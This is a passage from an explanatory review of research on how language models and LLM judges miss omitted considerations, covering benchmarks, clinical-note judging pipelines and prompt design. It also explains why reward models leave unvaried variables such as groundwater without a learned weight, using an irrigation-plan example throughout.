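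To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For every feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. Identical lists would score 1. Lists from unrelated dilemmas scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, which set a floor for each model. With irrelevant material added, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above their floors. The number of features often changed, but Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how finely the models divided up the same content. A very small older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the method can detect failure.

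The average similarity score is less able to detect the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original dilemma. After the additions, it keeps nine, each with a similarity of 0.86, and drops the tenth, whose closest remaining match scores only 0.61. The average falls to 0.835, still far above the floor, even though the missing feature might have decided the case. The researchers also pooled three answers to each version before comparing them, so a feature that appeared in only one of the three counted as found. They acknowledge that the change in the number of features could reflect real moral differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

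Stability also doesn't show that a list was right to begin with. Kilov and colleagues note that a model giving the same generic list for everything would look perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to claim that models do well on clean dilemmas.

The 2026 test was also easier than the 2025 one because its dilemmas expressed the moral considerations more clearly. GPT-5.4 wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers gave priority to those with the clearest moral vocabulary. The 2025 scenarios had lost such vocabulary, so a reader had to infer that Ethan might have seen neglected children. The newer test also did not repeat the question about missing information. It is good evidence that 2026 models still take account of clearly expressed considerations when irrelevant text surrounds them, but much weaker evidence about considerations that a model has to infer.

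### Comparing models with experts' lists

Stability tests cannot show how much a model missed both times. Measuring that requires deciding in advance what a good answer should contain. *MOREBENCH* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. About 39 percent of the resulting 23,018 criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations and underlying assumptions.

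The researchers then examined the thinking traces of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. A thinking trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked each trace against the criteria. On average, the models satisfied 52.7 percent of the criteria for identifying considerations, so they missed nearly half of what the experts wanted. The range was wide:

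| Model | Criteria for identifying considerations satisfied |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% |

Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. In a dilemma about using AI for mental-health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not recognize that relying too heavily on AI chess tutors could weaken students' independent thinking and so harm their results in the next tournament. GPT-5-mini inferred this from the coaches' worry about critical thinking. Recognizing that a new irrigation scheme could lower the water table takes the same sort of inference.

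The percentages probably understate how many considerations the models identified. For proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, outsiders generally see a summary of the trace, which may omit some considerations. Smaller models also often scored higher than larger ones from the same family, and *MOREBENCH* suggests that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a consideration could affect a large model's answer without appearing in its trace. The scoring standard was also high. Traces of about 500 words that experts wrote to be high quality averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 on the overall measure, where a perfect trace scores 1.

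Even with these allowances, the results count against the idea that generally more capable models are more thorough. Scores on *MOREBENCH* had almost no correlation with scores on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, or with users' preferences between chatbots (correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216). Models with better traces did not reliably give better final answers either. The correlation between the two was 0.21 on the regular measure and 0.47 after a correction for length, and with so few models, either could be due to chance.

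The models did somewhat worse at combining considerations than at identifying them, satisfying 47.9 percent of the criteria for a logical process. Those criteria test whether the trace explains how one consideration bears on another. They come closer to measuring how much weight a model gives a consideration than checking for a mention would, but they still assess the explanation, not its effect on the recommendation.

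### What models include when nobody asks

A moral dilemma prompts a model to look for moral considerations. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary tasks without that cue: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three human reviewers considered important, such as warning travelers about bad weather. They then wrote prompts that stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. Automatic checkers, which agreed with human judgments about 96 percent of the time, recorded which requirements each answer met.

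Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o (August 2024 version), o3-mini and Llama 3.3. They counted a model as able to guess an unstated requirement only if at least 98 percent of its answers met it. By that strict standard, the models guessed the requirement in 41.1 percent of cases. The reasoning model, o3-mini, did only slightly better than the average, at 44.7 percent. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites the 41.1 percent figure as the rate at which models silently assume missing information, but in the experiment it is the rate at which they guessed the requirement successfully.

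Familiar requirements were the easiest to guess. The rate was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, and 65.2 percent for requirements that the researchers had taken from existing prompts. It was only 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases. For example, a reminder about visas is useful only for a trip abroad, so the model has to recognize the situation before it can meet the requirement. Groundwater is a consideration of this type, since it matters for a farm plan that depends on wells but hardly at all for one that depends on rain.

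The 22.9 percent figure shows how seldom a developer can count on a model to raise a conditional consideration almost every time, not how likely the model is to raise one in a given answer. A model that warned about the weather in nine out of ten relevant answers would still fail the 98 percent test. On average, answers met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out than when the prompt stated it, which is a considerable drop but far from total neglect.

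Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on what else was in the prompt. Success rates varied more than twice as much across prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 models. When a newer version replaced an older one, success fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9 percent of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share of stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write text that readers could skim and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support.

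Suppose a water ministry tests an evaluator and finds that it always asks about aquifers. If this behaviour is as fragile as the behaviour that Yang and colleagues measured, the evaluator may stop asking after a model update or when someone rewrites an unrelated part of its instructions. The ministry could easily miss the change, because the prompt never told the evaluator to ask. The analogy is limited because the models in the experiment were producing their own text, whereas an evaluator has to notice what another author has omitted. Those models are also all at least a year and a half old, and their successors may well guess more.

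Models can miss considerations even when the prompt states them, especially when it states many at once. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. The drop was much larger for some requirements than for others. Llama 3.3's success rate at mentioning transport options fell by 63.9 percentage points, although no other requirement obviously conflicted with that one.

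Prompts that list fewer requirements can work better. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state, and it tended to drop those that the model already met by default. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45 percent shorter and scored 3.8 percent higher on the full set of requirements. This suggests that instructions for an evaluator of farm plans should include conditional matters such as groundwater and omit reminders about things like clear formatting that the model handles anyway. The choice has to be made again for each new model, which may not meet the same requirements by default.

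## Why do language-model judges miss omissions, and what helps them?

A model that knows a lot about aquifers can still overlook a missing groundwater forecast if it is bad at noticing missing text in general. Researchers can test for this by showing a model both a complete document and a copy with parts removed, so that it needs no outside knowledge to find the gaps.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models poems, sequences of numbers and records of code changes, each paired with a copy that lacked about a tenth of the lines. The models had to list the missing lines, which a simple computer program could do perfectly.

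The researchers scored the answers with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of listed lines that were missing and recall (R) is the share of missing lines that the model listed. A model that lists the whole document has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71 percent. GPT-4.1 averaged 49 percent and GPT-4o 42 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on the code changes.

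For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code changes and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code. On average, they scored about 57 points lower on omissions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a reader can spot a line about Harry Potter in code without looking at the original.

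Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism they use to draw on earlier parts of their input. As a model processes each piece of text, it compares a query with a key for every earlier piece and draws most heavily on the pieces whose keys match best. An inserted line has keys that the model can attend to, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy.

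To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67 to 83 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the markers also revealed where the gaps were and how many there were, which would help any reader. The markers can't serve as a remedy, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

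Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for judges because a plan with one serious omission is a case of this kind. Reasoning helped only a little, raising scores by 7.9 percent on average for the two models tested both with and without it. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better on this test.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Judges seldom have an intact copy of the text they are judging, but they sometimes have its source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. A judge reads the transcript and the note to look for problems. It has to work out which facts from a long conversation belong in the note, and the note may word them differently. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors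 in such notes.

To be certain of what was missing, the researchers used models to list the facts in each transcript and correct a reference note until it agreed with the list. They then made copies with one error each, which gave 500 pairs of notes. The flawed note omitted a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. All the consultations were acted or invented.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the checks. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also included notes from which they had removed the main statement of a fact but not every trace of it.

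The researchers tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs had no question about completeness, so one of them scoring exactly 0.50 is unsurprising. But the four that included such a question still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

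In practice a judge sees a single note without the other version to compare it with, so its usefulness depends on how often it flags notes with omissions and how often it flags complete ones by mistake. The design with the highest paired score flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the complete ones. Two yes-or-no designs flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of the complete ones.

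These results come from one GPT-family model that answered without reasoning first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which can't run with reasoning fully off, did better. Asked once for a score that covered completeness, it reached 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on added or altered facts. It also flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4 percent of the complete ones. The choice of model therefore matters considerably, but Gemini was still much worse at finding omissions than other errors.

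### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

Fox and colleagues tried several ways of improving the judges without changing the basic task. (Fox is at the company Composo, so the researchers may have a commercial interest in the results.) The prompt for one of the judges, their own production judge, said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes that the judge flagged to 26 percent, from 13 percent with the line deleted. The false alarm rate stayed at 12 percent, which was already too high for practical use.

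Voting helped even less. Combining eight answers raised the best design's paired score from 0.585 to 0.634. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it can't correct for a fact that the judge misses every time.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite the prompt after reading about the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains held up in a final test on 47 consultations not used in the search. For example, the new prompt for the best ordinary judge passed the search's acceptance test but raised the paired score by only 0.004 in the final test.

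The winning prompt from an early search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It did poorly at first because the researchers had turned reasoning off and limited the length of the answer, which left the judge no room to list and check the facts. When they later let the judge reason, the same prompt became one of their two best methods.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

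A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular text to look for, but it can answer "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" by searching the note. Fox and colleagues' other successful method turns the general question into specific ones like this in four steps.

1. A model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the important facts, about 39 on average.
2. A second pass removes facts that are unsupported or duplicated and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
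3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. The single-call prompt from the search flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent when the researchers counted any score below 10 out of 10 as a flag. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

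| Judge | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered facts | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.500 | 0.875 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also checks completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Also checks completeness, 0–10 score, asked eight times | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
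| Four-step pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call that lists and checks, with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

False alarms matter a lot when most notes are complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would correctly flag about 25 notes and wrongly flag 24 complete ones, so about half of its flags would be right. The one-call method would correctly flag 37 notes and wrongly flag 56. The yes-or-no judge in the second row would correctly flag 42 but wrongly flag 289, so only about one in eight of its flags would be right.

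The list and the separate verdicts both help, but the verdicts help more. On the notes held back for testing, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. A judge that had the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt but still gave one overall score reached 0.634, and one that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.786. Extra reasoning raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.670, or 0.699 with the list, which is still below the score from checking each fact separately.

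Detecting omissions also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Complete notes covered 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. The researchers caught 7.6 percent of the notes with omissions by flagging those with low coverage, and 20.6 percent by flagging every note that lacked a critical fact. Both methods used the same verdicts and had the same false-alarm rate. A plan evaluator that averages 50 equally weighted criteria has the same problem, since a plan that ignores groundwater would lose only 2 percent of its score.

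The pipeline is worse than any of the eight ordinary designs at detecting added or altered facts, because an invented fact doesn't make any of the listed facts disappear. Anyone who uses it therefore needs a second judge to look for invented facts.

Neither method handles omissions well when the note mentions the missing fact elsewhere. A note might leave a finding out of the examination section but refer to it in the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the one-call method flagged four. Less information is lost in these cases, but a reader who looks only in the examination section will miss the finding. Similarly, a plan might mention an aquifer in an annex on permits but leave it out of the harvest forecast. A judge that checks only whether the plan mentions groundwater would miss that omission.

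The advantage also shrank on real notes from commercial products. Fox and colleagues tested 87 notes in which an earlier review had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had found no problem. At their original thresholds, both methods flagged far more notes of both kinds, because real notes leave out more than the constructed ones did. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the one-call method flagged 32.2 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2 percent of the others. The best ordinary judge, unadjusted, flagged 29.9 percent and 9.8 percent. The new method was still better, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

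### How do physicians compare?

Fox and colleagues did not ask physicians to search the same notes for omissions, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

The two new methods have detection rates similar to those of the physicians, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. In other experiments that Fox and colleagues collected, people detected up to 92 percent of errors, depending on the task and on whether they could see the source. The evidence still suggests that the large gap between omissions and other errors is a weakness of the models rather than of reviewers in general.

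One of the study's authors, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, without knowing which judgment came from which, though the sample is small and the reviewer was not independent. The physician agreed less with the pipeline's grades of importance. Of ten facts the pipeline had graded critical, the physician agreed on only one at first, and on six after seeing the pipeline's reasons. All ten seemed clinically significant to the physician, so the pipeline was finding facts that mattered but may have been overrating them.

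### Recognizing an item is easier than listing them all

A judge that checks facts one by one needs a complete list of them, and models are worse at producing such a list than at judging the items on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference with tasks that have exact answers. They gave a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model listed every word that fitted the rule, and in the other it judged the words one at a time.

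Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model without reasoning. From the smallest to the largest, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging, but the gap between the two tasks did not close. The models were given all 15 words, so they did not have to recall anything. They also understood the rules. When the three smaller models were asked to write the rule as a short computer program, their programs picked out the right words almost perfectly.

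A second experiment was closer to what a judge does. Models reviewed answer keys listing the words that can express a given meaning, according to the dictionary database WordNet. The researchers had added two wrong words to some keys and removed two correct words from others. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong words, but only 10 and 15 percent of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model found 38 percent of the missing words. But when a key was complete, it proposed more than five extra words on average, so it may have found many of the missing words just by adding words freely.

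A missing word is harder to notice than a wrong one because the reviewer first has to think of it, which the author of the key failed to do. For words already in the key, the reviewer only has to ask whether each one belongs there.

False alarms complicate the comparison for stronger models. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 review keys for the 15-word lists, with all the candidate words in view. It caught 94 percent of the wrong words and 64 percent of the missing ones, which looks much more balanced. But it also proposed removing words from 64 percent of the correct keys and adding words to 54 percent of them. Subtracting these rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones. This narrows the gap from 31 points to 21, but the 9 points for missing words could be due to chance, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-5.1 was finding missing words at all.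 The correction is rough and may be too severe, since proposing some unnecessary word is easier than naming the particular word that is missing.

Reasoning can close the gap between listing and judging when a compact rule defines the set. When GPT-5.1 could reason before listing the words that fitted a rule, its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost the same as its F1 for judging. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each of the 15 words, which turns the listing task into a series of judgments.

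The benefit is less dependable when there is no such rule. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write tests for programs from a description of what the programs should do. Good tests accept every correct program and reject the faulty ones. Without reasoning, both models wrote tests that rejected many correct programs. Reasoning greatly improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests, though they remained less accurate than its direct judgments of the same programs. GPT-5.1's tests did not improve.

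Another possible remedy is to ask a model for several lists and combine them. Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts from each of four Qwen2.5 models, then asked each model to remove the wrong items from its own pooled list. Even before filtering, the pooled lists contained at most 55 percent of the correct items. The filtered lists were no better overall than a single attempt, because the models were poor at recognizing their own mistakes.

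### What does an incomplete list cost in training?

Developers can use model-written answer keys and criteria as rewards for training other models. Anything these leave out then affects what the trained model learns. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with vocabulary questions that asked for one word with a given meaning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the answer keys, which contained only 51 percent of the answers in WordNet. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, changing only the keys. It gave an answer that WordNet accepts 72.6 percent of the time when trained with the model-written keys, and 91.1 percent of the time when trained with WordNet's own keys.

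Omissions account for only part of that difference. The model-written keys also accepted wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues think rewarding these did more harm than the omissions. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, and testing both models against it favours the one that learned from it.

They therefore repeated the experiment with questions that have exact answers, such as naming a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. Here the model-written keys contained 93 percent of the correct answers, and accuracy was only 1.9 points lower (95.3 percent compared with 97.2). In both experiments, the model-written keys did worse in all six pairs of training runs, but the accuracy gap was much smaller when the keys were nearly complete.

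A developer who has only the model-written key can't detect this problem. When the trained model gives a correct answer that the key lacks, the answer counts as wrong, so the developer measures only how well the model matches the key.

### A plan has no transcript

Omissions are harder to catch in the irrigation plan than in clinical notes, because a judge of clinical notes can check them against a transcript that mentions the patient's allergy. An evaluator of the plan has no document showing that groundwater belongs in it, so it has to produce the list of considerations itself, which is the weaker of the two skills that Chen and colleagues measured.

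A pipeline can miss omissions even when its list of facts is nearly complete. Fox and colleagues tested their fact extraction on consultations whose facts people had already written down, and it recovered 646 of 650. Gaps in the list therefore probably explain few of the omissions that their pipeline missed. Many of the missing facts were not critical enough to trigger a flag, and others still appeared elsewhere in the note. When the researchers let supporting facts trigger a flag too, the pipeline caught 59.0 percent of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete ones.

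A plan evaluator can fail at each of these stages as well as at making the list. In an invented example, an evaluator lists groundwater for half of the plans that need a groundwater forecast but lack one. When groundwater is on the list, the evaluator reports the missing forecast in 90 percent of cases, and it treats the omission as critical in 80 percent of the cases it reports. It then flags 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36 percent of the plans that it should flag. Moderate failure rates at each stage can therefore produce a low overall detection rate.

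### Judges that write their own criteria

Some judges write their own principles or rubric for each task before scoring, which saves a developer from writing criteria for every possible plan. Ordinary judges don't list criteria first, but the value of this step depends on which criteria the judge includes. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the best of five ways of generating criteria recovered only 54 percent of those that human experts wrote. The judge that accepted an assumed interest rate in the savings question did so because none of its criteria covered whether the user had given a rate.

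Fox and colleagues tested a judge of this type on the clinical notes. It wrote a checklist of about 25 items from each transcript and then answered each item. Its paired score on omissions was 0.647, hardly better than the best ordinary judge's 0.634. It flagged 68 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 51 percent of the complete ones. So writing a checklist first is not enough on its own, even when the judge has the transcript.

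Another judge in the same study used a longer list, extracting about 62 facts from each transcript and flagging any note that did not fully cover them. Its paired score on omissions was much higher, at 0.81, but it flagged nearly 99 percent of the complete notes, because no sensible note includes everything that came up in a consultation. Sensible plans also leave details out, so a useful evaluator has to decide which considerations are serious enough for their absence to count against a plan.

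The criteria also need to be specific. Fox and colleagues tested G-Eval, which scores a text on several general qualities, and it reached only 0.568 on omissions. A general criterion such as "The plan considers its environmental effects" leaves the judge to work out what those effects might be, and a paragraph about birds might satisfy it. A specific criterion such as "The plan forecasts the water table for the next twenty years" gives the judge a definite statement to look for.

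Having a second model review the rubric may not fill its gaps. If reviewing criteria is like reviewing the answer keys in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer will remove bad criteria more reliably than it adds missing ones. Repeated reviews could then leave a rubric with few mistakes that still omits groundwater.

Chen and colleagues report some evidence of this from a school-testing system they operated, in which language models wrote the answer keys and then reviewed them. An AI grader found 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions in the keys. Over successive reviews, wrong inclusions became rarer and omissions more common. But when the researchers reran the grader on answers of this kind that it had marked as failing, it repeated its verdict only a quarter of the time, so its counts at most suggest which error was more common.

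### Why plans might be easier in some ways

The facts in a medical conversation are often arbitrary, so a judge can't infer from general medical knowledge that a particular patient is allergic to clindamycin. The serious risks of irrigation, such as falling groundwater, salt building up in the soil and less water for farms downstream, are much more predictable. A model has probably read about all of these many times, so recalling them may be easier than keeping track of 39 unrelated details.

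An evaluator can also do a good job by remembering only the few considerations that could change its decision, whereas Chen and colleagues' models lost marks for every word they left out. Long plans still call for caution, because the models that Kilov and colleagues tested were slightly better than lay people at naming further information, but mostly lost that advantage when the relevant facts were harder to pick out.

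The results on reasoning suggest a way to make listing easier. For everything the plan uses, such as water, land, labour and electricity, a judge could answer two questions: where does it come from, and will it last? Groundwater would then come up as the answer to a specific question, much as a reasoning model found the right words by applying a rule to each of the 15. This would miss harms that have nothing to do with what the plan uses. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested judges on plans, so we don't know how well this would work.

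People can also write the list. A water ministry that reviews many irrigation plans could have its engineers list the critical considerations once, then ask a language model to check each plan against one consideration at a time. The model would do only the part of the task it does best, and Zhang and colleagues' judge was far more accurate with human criteria than with its own. But the list would cover only the risks the engineers had thought of, so the ministry would still depend on the model to raise any others.

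## What weight does a variable get if it never varied in training?

Even when a plan states its groundwater forecast, its score depends on how much the evaluator penalizes a falling water table. In the reversed valley case, the reward model's input includes the forecast in the annex, but the model was trained only on comparisons between rain-fed farms.

### Why the comparisons carry no information

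Describe each option A by a list of numbers φ(A), one for each variable, and let its score be w·φ(A), which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that people prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) )

Take two variables, the harvest h in thousands of tonnes and the yearly fall of the water table g in metres. The quantity inside σ is then

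w_h × (h_A − h_B) + w_g × (g_A − g_B)

If the water table falls equally fast under both farms, the second product is zero whatever w_g is. Weights of −8, 0 and +50 all predict the same choices, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish between them.

Groundwater cancels within each pair even if it differs between pairs. For example, half of the pairs could compare two farms above a failing aquifer, and the other half two farms above a healthy one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model fits the preferences equally well if you add to its scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt. So if the prompt describes a valley and the two answers propose crops for it, the comparison can't show how good or bad the valley's condition is.

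Ratings of single items avoid this problem. People who rate farms one at a time can give lower ratings to farms above failing aquifers, and a model can learn from the difference. A model can also learn about groundwater from comparisons if groundwater changes the value of other variables, for example if an extra tonne of wheat is worth less where the wells are about to fail.

### What sets the weight instead

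When the data leave a weight open, the training method determines it. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the weights in small steps. After a comparison in which people preferred A, it changes the groundwater weight by

η × (1 − p) × (g_A − g_B)

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. When g_A equals g_B the change is zero, so the weight ends training at its starting value.

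Developers often add a penalty on large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. With the usual penalty, λ/2 times the square of each weight, every step also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ. The comparisons counteract this shrinkage for useful weights but not for the groundwater weight, which shrinks towards zero. If ηλ is 0.001, less than 1 percent of it remains after 5,000 steps.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it on the comparisons. If the prior treats the groundwater and harvest weights as independent, the comparisons never change its belief about the groundwater weight. But the evaluator might assume that people who care a lot about harvests also care about the water that future harvests need, in which case learning about the harvest weight also shifts its belief about the groundwater weight.

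Suppose the correct weights are +2 for each thousand tonnes of harvest and −8 for each metre the water table falls per year, and that every evaluator has learned the harvest weight correctly from the rain-fed comparisons. The irrigation plan yields 5,000 tonnes more than rain-fed farming but lowers the water table by two metres a year. Under the correct weights, it scores 2 × 5 − 8 × 2 = −6 relative to rain-fed farming, so the evaluator should reject it.

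| Source of the groundwater weight | Weight per metre | Irrigation's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard | −8 | −6 | reject |
| Gradient descent from a random start at 0.3 | 0.3 | +10.6 | approve |
| Gradient descent with a penalty | 0 | +10 | approve |
| Bayesian prior centred on −3 | −3 | +4 | approve |
| Bayesian prior centred on −6 | −6 | −2 | reject |

All these evaluators predict choices between rain-fed farms equally well, so testing them on more such farms can't show which evaluators would approve the irrigation plan.

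A few comparisons that vary groundwater can change its weight substantially. Suppose the prior is centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 2, and a handful of these comparisons give an estimate of −8 with a standard error of 2. The prior and the estimate are equally precise, so the evaluator's new weight is halfway between them, at −5.5. Irrigation's lead becomes −1, and the evaluator rejects the plan. In this model, another 100,000 comparisons between rain-fed farms would leave the groundwater weight at −5.5.

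Even a variable that varies in training can get the wrong weight if it always changes together with another one. Suppose that in every comparison, each extra thousand tonnes of harvest comes with an extra half-metre of yearly fall in groundwater. People then turn down larger harvests, because each extra thousand tonnes has a net value of 2 − 8 × 0.5 = −2. The data determine only the sum w_h + 0.5 × w_g = −2. A small penalty on squared weights gives −1.6 for the harvest and −0.8 for groundwater, so the evaluator treats food as harmful. If new seeds later add 5,000 tonnes without using any groundwater, it will subtract 8 points when it should add 10.

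### Treating the weight as unknown

An evaluator can also treat the missing weight as unknown. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for robots whose designers write the reward by hand. In the paper's example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't penalize lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it will drive straight through if it follows her reward literally.

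They suggest that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true weights w) ∝ exp( β × value, under w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training )

Here β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The training environment had no lava, so Alice would have been equally satisfied with the same reward whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether she minds lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to a feature throughout the training environment doesn't change the robot's conclusions, because the constant cancels out, as in the farm comparisons.

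Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach did much better than literal obedience in a simulated world with lava. But the robot avoids lava only because it is cautious, and caution can also rule out good options. Suppose an evaluator thinks the groundwater weight could equally well be −8 or +8, and judges each plan by the worse of the two. It scores the irrigation plan at −6 and correctly rejects it. A second plan would raise the water table by two metres a year and reduce the harvest by 1,000 tonnes. Its correct score is +14, but the cautious evaluator gives it −18 and also rejects it. The evaluator can't tell damage from repair unless it knows at least whether a falling water table is good or bad.

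### What trained reward models do with rare and hidden variables

A reward model may extend a pattern from its training data to cases that the data barely cover. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of a simulated robot's attempts to feed a patient. The model predicted the preferred attempt in 97.6 percent of new comparisons. Yet a robot trained to maximize the model's score succeeded only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward.

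Nearly all the training attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to a lower signed distance from the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. A spoon behind the patient's head therefore scored better than one at the mouth. Few comparisons included that position, so the data did little to correct the mistake.

Tien and colleagues also tested leaving out a variable that did affect the preferences. When they removed the food from the reward model's input, the resulting robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited input succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failure. The reward model had given too much weight to the features in its input, including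 a joint angle that had nothing to do with feeding.

This is the other kind of failure, because the food varied but was not stated. It shows that leaving a variable out of the input can also distort the weights of the variables that remain. For example, suppose a reward model learns from people's judgments of farm reports that don't mention groundwater, but the people considered it anyway. The model may then give groundwater's weight to whatever usually accompanies its use, such as the number of pumps.

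### Asking people for the missing weights

People can supply a missing weight if the evaluator asks about the right variable. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) designed a way for robots to ask such questions. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot first learns from demonstrations by a simulated teacher who may ignore one or two relevant features, such as the distance to the person.

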